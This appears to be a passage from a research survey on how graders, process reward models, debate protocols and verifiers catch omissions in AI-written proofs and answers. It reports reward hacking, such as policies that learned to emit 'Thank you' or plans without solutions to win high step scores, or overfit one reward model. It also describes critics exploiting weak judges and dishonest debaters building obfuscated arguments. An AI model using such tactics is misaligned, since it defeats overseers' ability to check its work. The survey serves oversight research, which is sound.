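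Math-Shepherd, another PRM, gets its labels automatically. A model completes the solution from a given step several times, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. But a wrong step also gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore uses a language model to judge whether a step is itself correct, even if the solution later reaches the right answer. Labelling by completion also gives a sound first half of a solution a high score when the second half is missing, if the model can usually write the rest.

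### A proof with half the cases missing

To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number, usually the product or the minimum. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and a model writes:

1. Let n be even, so n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Then n² + n = 4k² + 2k.
3. This equals 2(2k² + k), so n² + n is even.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and treats process reward modelling as the task of finding the first wrong step. By that definition, this proof has no wrong step. If a PRM gives each of the three steps 0.98, the product is 0.98³, or about 0.94. If the scores are independent probabilities, this is the probability that all three steps are correct. That may be a good estimate, even though the proof doesn't cover odd n.

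A complete proof needs three more steps for the odd case: n = 2k + 1, so n² + n = (2k + 1)(2k + 2), which equals 2(2k + 1)(k + 1). A third version could leave out the odd case and instead add seven true but useless remarks. If every step again scores 0.98, the totals are:

| Proof | Steps | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even case only | 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.94 |
| Both cases | 6 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 5.88 |
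| Even case with padding | 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 9.80 |

No column ranks the complete proof above the other two. All three proofs have the same minimum, the padded proof has the highest sum, and the short proof has the highest product. Lightman and colleagues mention that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions. Here that bias gives a higher score to the proof that leaves out the odd case, and an even shorter proof would score higher still. Step 1 alone scores 0.98, and a proof with no steps scores 1, because the product of no numbers is 1.

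A step grader could have caught this omission if the proof had ended with "so n² + n is even for every whole number n". That sentence doesn't follow from the even case, so it is a wrong step. A step grader can detect an omission when a later step depends on the missing part.

### Training on step scores

Summing matters most in reinforcement learning, because the standard way to value a step is to add up the rewards from that step onwards:

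value of step t = average of (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

Here r_t is the score of step t and γ is a discount factor, often set to 1. Any extra step with a positive score raises the value of every step before it, even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how summing step scores affects one real solution with nine steps. The first three steps only planned the solution, and the process reward model (PRM) scored them 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six tried to carry out the plan, and four of them had negative scores. When each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores, the planning steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit, including two that had scored well. Training on such examples makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model eventually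 learned to plan without solving anything.

Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice they use a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight before summing:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

Low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. In the nine-step example, with T = 1, all nine steps now received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most. With a strict minimum, padding can never raise the overall score, and it lowers the score only if an added step scores worse than the worst step already there.

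With summing, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average benchmark score had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3%, slightly better than training on final answers (48.3%). But around training step 270, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to leave the answer empty, and these replies got high scores even though they omitted the whole solution. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

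The product has problems in training too. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used it as the reward on a set of hard problems. The PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. That alone is weak evidence, because no method in the paper made much progress on those problems. But the PRM used in training gave the solutions an average score of 0.51, while a different PRM gave the same solutions 0.03. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that scored well with one particular PRM. In a separate comparison, a small model trained on the product solved 14.2% of problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, against 39.8% after training on final answers. For a larger model, training on the product was worse by less than one percentage point.

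Agrawal and colleagues' method uses final answers when the sampled solutions are a mix of right and wrong, and step scores only when all of them are wrong. In that case it sums the scores of later steps, like the method Cheng and colleagues blame for the collapse, but compares each sum with the average for the same problem. When step scores weren't restricted to failed problems, the small model's MATH-500 score dropped from 41.6% to 34.0%. Both groups therefore constrain the PRM with final answers, which proofs don't have.

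### What the benchmarks measure

For each of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, a grader must name the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. Wrong steps include "completeness errors", such as a missing condition or justification that affects whether the solution is valid. But the experts who labeled the solutions didn't record which kind of error they had found, so a ProcessBench score can't be used to measure how many omissions a grader misses. Zheng and colleagues also discarded solutions in which the experts accepted every step but the final answer was wrong, which is how a solution that omits a case would look. Under 1% of solutions were discarded for this reason, and some of these may have been the experts' mistakes.

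Scores on ProcessBench have risen a lot. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained in 2025 had an average F1 of 57.5, just above the 56.5 of the best PRM in the original benchmark paper. In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues measured scores between 79.8 and 84.9 for four commercial models, and 83.0 for a small model they had trained on PRM800K.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) separates the kinds of error. GPT-4o inserted faults into correct solutions, and three of the nine fault categories are relevant here. "Non-redundancy" tests whether a grader notices unnecessary steps, "non-circular logic" tests for circular reasoning, and "prerequisite sensitivity" tests for missing premises or conditions. The table also includes ordinary false statements for comparison. Random guessing scores 50 overall.

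| Fault | Humans | Average open PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 68.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Missing premises | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| False statements | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| All nine categories | 83.8 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

The Qwen model was the best open PRM overall, but it was no better than guessing at finding unnecessary steps. Both models were also about 13 points worse at detecting missing premises than at detecting false statements. The missing-premise category is still easier than the parity proof in one respect, because the omission leaves an average of 2.5 faulty steps per solution for a grader to flag.

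These models date from early 2025, and graders have improved since. The newest results don't give scores by category, and they use a different measure, which is how often a grader finds the first error. The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested found it in 47% to 49% of cases. These scores may be low partly because nearly a quarter of the benchmark's faults are unnecessary or circular steps, which a grader looking for incorrect mathematics could reasonably accept.

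### How well do models grade written proofs?

One proof in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' own benchmark is unfinished. It was supposed to show that a sum of quadratics is zero at two different points, but it establishes an inequality and then ends at step 19, which introduces S as a name for a certain sum. All four commercial models accepted all 19 steps. The only grader to flag anything was a version of the researchers' own, which flagged the last step.

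Introducing S is not a mistake, but the benchmark counts the last step of a proof as incorrect if the proof stops too early. It scores only the step labels, so a grader couldn't get credit for saying that every step was fine but the proof was incomplete. The commercial models may therefore have understood the proof better than their scores suggest. The example mainly shows that a list of step labels is a poor way to record that a proof is incomplete.

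Grades for whole proofs avoid that difficulty. IMO-GradingBench contains about 1,000 human-graded proofs, and about 30% are fully correct. The small model trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of the proofs. Even if it accepted every correct one, it must also have accepted at least about 70% of those that were wrong or incomplete. The same model scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, so skill at finding wrong steps in short solutions doesn't guarantee skill at judging proofs. The commercial models did much better, with balanced accuracies between 80.7% and 85.4%, although that measure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

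In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared models with experts. They made 48 flawed solutions by planting errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Graders marked each from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large differences most. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

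Many of the models gave marks that were too high. Even with the reference solution and marking scheme, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Ospanov and colleagues cut Gemini's excess to 0.3 marks by having a model argue for each of the eight possible marks and then judge the arguments, but their method needs a reference solution, so it wouldn't work for a new theorem.

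Models can also notice an omission and fail to act on it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, says that language models judge a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". A model may correctly point out that a proof lacks a fundamental assumption and still award generous partial credit. In one graph problem, the argument worked only if the graph was connected. A human expert gave half marks to proofs that omitted this assumption, but the language models didn't penalise the omission properly.

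Experts don't always agree on what counts as incomplete, either. In *GTBench* (2026), three experts and a language model classified the errors in proofs about graph theory. For problems on connectivity, the experts often found incomplete reasoning where the model found only faulty logic. For problems about long paths, it was the other way round. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, and not much more than they agreed with the model.

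Automatic grades are more dependable as averages than individually. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) graded proofs by 14 models and found correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between the models' average automatic and human grades. An average can be accurate even when individual grades are wrong, because generous and harsh mistakes cancel out. The paper therefore recommends that people check individual grades.

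Models also seem better at finding unsound reasoning behind a correct answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements of such solutions reached an F1 of 0.90 against expert judgements. A solution that jumps to its answer without deriving it does leave a visible step that doesn't follow.

A grader can find omissions more directly by starting from a list of what the proof needs. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, instructs its grader to go through the marking scheme and check whether each required step occurs in the proof. For the parity theorem, a scheme with separate marks for even and odd n would expose the missing case. But someone has to write the scheme, and it can omit things too. It can also lead a grader to reject a valid proof. Another proof of the theorem observes that n² + n = n(n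 + 1), and that one of two consecutive numbers is always even. A grader that follows the scheme too literally would reject this proof because it doesn't treat even and odd n separately.

### Can checking the reported flaws reveal an unreported one?

A grader that looks for omissions may also report some that don't exist. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), which uses a learned verifier to train a model that writes proofs, adds a second check of whether the flaws the verifier reports are real.

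The second-level check measures the precision of the verifier's report, which is the share of reported flaws that are real. If a proof has four flaws and the verifier correctly reports only two, precision is 100% and the check finds no error, even though recall is 50%. If the verifier reads the parity proof and reports no flaws, the check has nothing to examine.

The second-level check can still help indirectly. It can remove the extra false alarms that come with more readings, which makes it practical to collect reports from many of them. If each reading independently has a 20% chance of noticing the missing odd case, ten readings all miss it only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Readings by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance of a miss is probably higher. In this situation the missing case is like an unsampled case, and more readings can expose it. But if the verifier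 checks only whether each step is correct, completeness is an unchecked property, and more readings won't help.

### What a proof checker adds

Lean, which checks formal proofs, keeps a list of goals that remain to be proved. When a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n splits into even and odd cases, Lean creates a goal for each case. The three steps above complete only one of them, so the other stays on the list and Lean rejects the proof.

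Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label steps without human raters. A Claude model wrote each proof in English and in Lean, one step at a time, without seeing Lean's response. The steps before the first one that Lean rejected counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers then trained a small grader on the English text alone. It labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of their test proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K. When it chose from up to 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a fully correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 32.4% for a random choice.

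One of these 2026 proofs contains a gap that several graders missed. The theorem concerns any 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, and states that some four of them multiply to a fourth power. A standard proof goes as follows:

1. There are nine primes below 26. For each number, note whether each prime occurs in it an even or odd number of times. This gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns.
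2. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, some two share a pattern, so we can keep setting pairs aside. This gives at least 737 pairs.
3. Take the square root of each pair's product. There are more than 512 pairs, so two of these roots share a pattern and also multiply to a square. The four numbers in those two pairs then multiply to a fourth power.

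Claude's version counts pairs in its fifth step but a set of square roots in its sixth. The two counts can differ because two pairs can have the same root, as when 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². This case is easy to handle, since the four numbers multiply to 6⁴, but the proof omits it. Lean rejected the formal version of the fifth step, which already counts roots. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the grader trained on PRM800K accepted the whole proof. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at the sixth step, which is arguably where the English version goes wrong.

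A rejection by Lean doesn't always mean that the mathematics is wrong, because a sound argument can fail if it is translated badly. A second model screened for such failures, but Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound in each of the two most common categories of mathematical error. An acceptance is much stronger evidence, but Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so anyone relying on the result has to check for such placeholders. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found one in a training proof that they had labelled correct.

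Lean also can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind, the same problem as with formal specifications of programs. A model could state the parity theorem as "for every n, if n is even, then n² + n is even". Lean would correctly accept the three-step proof, because it fully proves this statement, which leaves out the case where n is odd.

Differences between a formal statement and the intended theorem can be hard to see. The formal version of the theorem about 1,985 numbers requires them to be natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and the set of prime factors of 0 is empty by convention, so the formal theorem allows 0. This does no harm here, because any product that includes 0 is 0, which is a fourth power. In another theorem, the same convention could make the formal statement false, or much easier to prove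 than the original. Someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended theorem, but that usually means reading far less than the whole proof.

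## Can a debate judge notice what neither side says?

A step grader has to notice a missing case by itself. Debate gives that job to a second model and rewards it for succeeding. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to mention anything damaging that the other left out.

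"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. The judge might choose Bali at this point, having forgotten that they need a new passport. Alice brings up the passport because it helps her win. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, which Alice had left out. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

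A little notation shows what the opponent adds. Let H(q, x) be 1 if the judge accepts argument x as settling question q. A judge who hears only Alice is checking that

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

If Bob can reply with any statement y, the condition becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Alice now needs an argument that holds up against anything Bob could add, including any fact she omitted. If both sides play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

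Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says five. To defend this, she must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says four up to 8 and one above it. Bob says the second count is wrong, so Alice has to split that half too. After four splits she is claiming that 13 is not prime, which the judge can check directly. For the primes up to about a million, 20 splits are enough. The judge only adds counts and tests one number, but Alice still loses for omitting one prime.

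### What the opponent needs

For Bob to correct an omission, four things have to go right:

- He can find what Alice left out.
- He gains by raising it.
- The rules give him room to raise it.
- The judge understands why it matters.

Suppose one debater omits a decisive fact and the opponent finds it 70% of the time. A judge who rules perfectly on everything the two sides say will still be wrong in the other 30% of cases. More rounds don't help if the opponent doesn't know the fact. If the rules also keep the opponent from raising it 5% of the time, and the judge fails to see its importance 10% of the time, debate corrects the omission in only about 60% of cases (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9).

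A judge can learn something from Bob's silence. Suppose half of Alice's answers contain a decisive omission, and Bob never raises a false objection. The probability of an omission when Bob stays silent is then

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23%

So Bob's silence counts in Alice's favour, but a judge who sides with her whenever he has no objection will be wrong in nearly a quarter of those debates.

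As with repeated readings of a proof, a second opponent helps less if it tends to miss the same facts as the first. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides and letting each side read the other's internal activations. That should help against deliberate omissions, because each side then knows what the other knows, but it doesn't help with facts that neither side knows.

The first debate experiment showed how the rules of debate can help a judge when one side selects evidence to mislead it. Irving and colleagues had two programs look at a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, could not see. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in total. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, so the experiment tested only selective evidence. Given six random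 pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could pick the most convincing of the nine wrong digits.

Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s. The rules allowed the programs to reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke, so the honest side could not show that a stroke was missing. For example, it could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

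Debates in ordinary language can have the same problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the debaters also argue about which answer is better given everything both sides said in that round, so that the honest debater can explain why the true claims are misleading.

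### When do competing parties disclose everything?

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which interested parties hold evidence that they can withhold but not fake. The classic result is from Milgrom and Roberts (1986). *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises it as showing that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Debate seems to meet this condition, because if exactly one of two answers is right, the side defending it wants the judge to know.

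But the parties must also be able to reveal the relevant facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for each patient. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better. The other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug would work well for them, or reveal nothing. The table gives each company's share of all patients, with company 1 first.

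| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If each company could also reveal whether its rival's drug works, it would gain by doing so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. A debate in which each side could only defend its own answer might fail in the same way, so it matters that debaters can attack each other's answers.

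Milgrom and Roberts also assumed that informed parties all have the same information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study parties who each have separate evidence and may have none. A party with no evidence can't prove that it has none, so the person deciding can't tell ignorance from concealment. If disclosure is free, each party reveals exactly what it would have revealed alone, so adding a second party gives the person deciding that party's evidence but no more of the first party's.

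Kartik and colleagues show that when revealing evidence takes effort or money, adding a second party can leave the person deciding worse off, even if the two parties want opposite outcomes. Each party expects the other's evidence to move the decision towards the truth anyway, so it has less to gain from revealing its own. If concealing evidence has a drawback instead, such as the risk of being caught and punished, each party reveals more when the other is present. This supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion that a debate judge punish misleading statements that the other side exposes.

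### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know at each split which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", in which the opponent can't locate the mistake. Both sides know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has many steps, only a few are faulty, and neither side can tell which.

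Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest side could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and the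 judge could not distinguish it from an honest one.

A dishonest debater can build an argument whose mistake is hard to find by repeatedly choosing claims that would support the wrong answer if true, and that have about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The opponent can object only that there is probably a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can make the same objection to a long, honest argument. If one step in 100 is wrong and the judge checks five at random, there is a 95% chance that all five will be correct, as they would be in an honest argument.

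Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges should trust an argument only if it is short enough for a debater to find any flaw in it, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the right result.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried to solve this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover can challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator can lower all its estimates to reflect that there is probably a mistake somewhere, without having to locate it.

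For this to be fair to an honest prover, the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates for the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument with 100 independent steps that fails if any step is wrong is unstable. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the probability that the whole argument holds drops from 100% to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the conclusion needed only 90 of the 100 steps to be right, its probability would stay above 99.99%.

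The paper illustrates this with a pull request, a proposed change to a program. Alice has to provide tests that cover the code well enough to show it probably works, even if Bob is unsure that any one test is enough evidence. If the tests miss a requirement, Bob can doubt their coverage without finding an input that makes the code fail.

The paper proves two results about the protocol:

- Completeness: an honest prover who gives a stable breakdown into solvable problems can always win.
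- Soundness: an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated, with about as much computation as the prover uses.

An honest prover needs only one stable argument, but it may not be able to find one for some true claims, and the protocol can then reject them. Rejecting a true claim is usually safer than accepting a false one, but it limits which questions debate can answer. Some ordinary arguments are long chains in which every step matters, and it isn't clear how many of them a prover could rewrite in a stable form.

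### What happens with real judges

In early experiments, the judge had to answer a reading comprehension question about a long text that only the debaters could read. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. The 2023 experiments used longer debates, in which debaters could quote the text and judges could respond between turns. Judges were more accurate with these debates than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

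These experiments tested omissions as well as false statements, because an adviser could mislead the judge by not mentioning a passage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which reviews them, attributes many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the judge could not see the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller and less consistent benefits on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. So part of the advantage of debate may come from showing the judge evidence that was hidden from them.

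A stronger judge can't easily make up for missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested single judges, without debate, on AI-written answers. In one case, someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a home. The AI system looked up three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in any of three attempts, but noticed the error when it also saw the passages.

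On one benchmark, three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge without the source did much worse than the weakest judge with it. Giving judges only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of their ability to find errors. A debater who quotes the right passage can therefore help a lot, but one of the debaters has to know that the passage matters.

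In newer debate experiments, the judge usually sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, both sides argued their positions, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself.

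| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

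The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's view. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

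Where debate helped, it cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting the two sides respond to each other changed no more than 6% of verdicts and did not improve the overall score. In these pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that when the critic missed a flaw, the judge usually missed it too.

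In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate. The model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems and also acted as the critic, while a weaker, fixed model was the judge. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on, and adding the critic kept them reliable for much longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

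Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle objection. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic would report a missing step in a solution that reached the right answer.

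Human judges are also sensitive to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. The judges had not read the story, and the debaters could not invent facts. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the culprit. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one language model, so less carefully selected rewrites might have a smaller effect.

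Debate can still correct mistaken first impressions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy significantly. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No voting method significantly helped groups of AI judges, even when the groups were larger. This is a concern for automated training because the judge would usually be a model.

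The digit experiment and the reading experiments test omissions most directly, because the judge depends on the debaters for evidence. In the detective-story experiments, the judge also cannot see all the evidence, but the researchers varied the style of argument, not which facts the debaters left out. The coding, logic and mathematics experiments let the judge see the whole answer and mainly test whether a critic can show that it is wrong. A more direct test of omissions would give both debaters a text with a known decisive fact and count how often neither of them mentions it.

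### Missed flaws and invented ones

As with a grader's report on a proof, checking a critic's objections can expose invented flaws but not missed ones.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries, and critiques from OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did the same for code. Both projects also found that critics report problems that don't exist, as Elasky and colleagues point out. To measure missed flaws, the CriticGPT researchers had people insert bugs into programs, so that they knew what the critic should find. They found that critiques that caught more bugs also tended to include more false ones. Saunders and colleagues reported that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. They also found signs that models can detect some flaws that they don't mention in their critiques, so a debate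 opponent may detect an omission without raising it.

More recent results differ on which mistake is more common. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics that had not been trained to win endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to correct ones, especially on the logic puzzles. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained critics to win against a weaker judge, and according to Kenton and colleagues, those critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Which mistake is more common therefore seems to depend on what the critic is rewarded for.

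Missing real errors and inventing false ones may also need different remedies. When Kumar and colleagues varied what a judge could see, all of the improvement in finding real errors came from access to the source. Stating the requirements did the most to reduce invented errors. Numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint also cut false complaints by about 14%. That rule suits contradictions better than omissions, since a critic who thinks a necessary fact is missing may have no sentence to cite.

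Feedback that invents flaws can be worse than no feedback. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a model wrote answers that had to satisfy a list of constraints, then revised its answers after reading comments from a judge who couldn't see the constraints. The share of constraints satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose instead to 87% when the researchers told the model to revise without giving it comments, and to 90% when they gave it an accurate list of the violated constraints.

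## What happens when a model is trained against a partial verifier?

When a verifier's score is also the training reward, each wrong submission it accepts makes similar submissions more likely, so it may accept far more wrong submissions at the end of training than at the start. Experiments have found different amounts of harm from this. In one, models learned to exploit the verifier within 150 steps. In another, models trained for 400 steps on weak tests ended up almost as good as models trained on much stronger tests.

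When a model's reward rises during training, the model may be getting better at the task or only better at satisfying the verifier. To tell which, researchers need to know the true quality of each submission, and for most tasks nobody does. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore built a task in which a computer can calculate that quality.

### A task with a known true score

The model has to explain why a gatekeeper, an ordered list of rules, allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. The decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. Each feature has only a few possible values, so a computer can list the decision for all 124,416 possible contexts.

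It can therefore check whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision by trying every combination of the others. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set with nothing to spare, so that without any one of its features the decision could change. A decision can have several such reasons. Let E be the features an explanation cites, R the features that occur in at least one minimal reason, and m a single minimal reason. Then

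precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|

recall = the largest value of |E ∩ m| / |m| for any m

The true score, which Arunkumar and colleagues call faithfulness, is the F1 score of the two, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Even this exact score doesn't penalize an explanation for omitting other reasons, because one complete reason is enough for full recall. In the earlier server example, "power failure" alone would get a perfect score.

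The researchers then made seven worse verifiers, each changing one part of the scoring, and trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on each. The model scored 0.731 after initial fine-tuning on example explanations. Training lasted 150 steps. At each step the model wrote eight explanations, and the training algorithm compared their scores with one another. The exact verifier also scored every explanation, but its scores did not affect training. The table gives the true score after training, measured on 96 cases from gatekeepers the model had not seen. Where there were two runs, it gives both scores.

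| Verifier | How it differs from the exact one | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No difference | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only how far the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.080 | 0.821 |
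| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Confuses features within a group | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Uses a rule list with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
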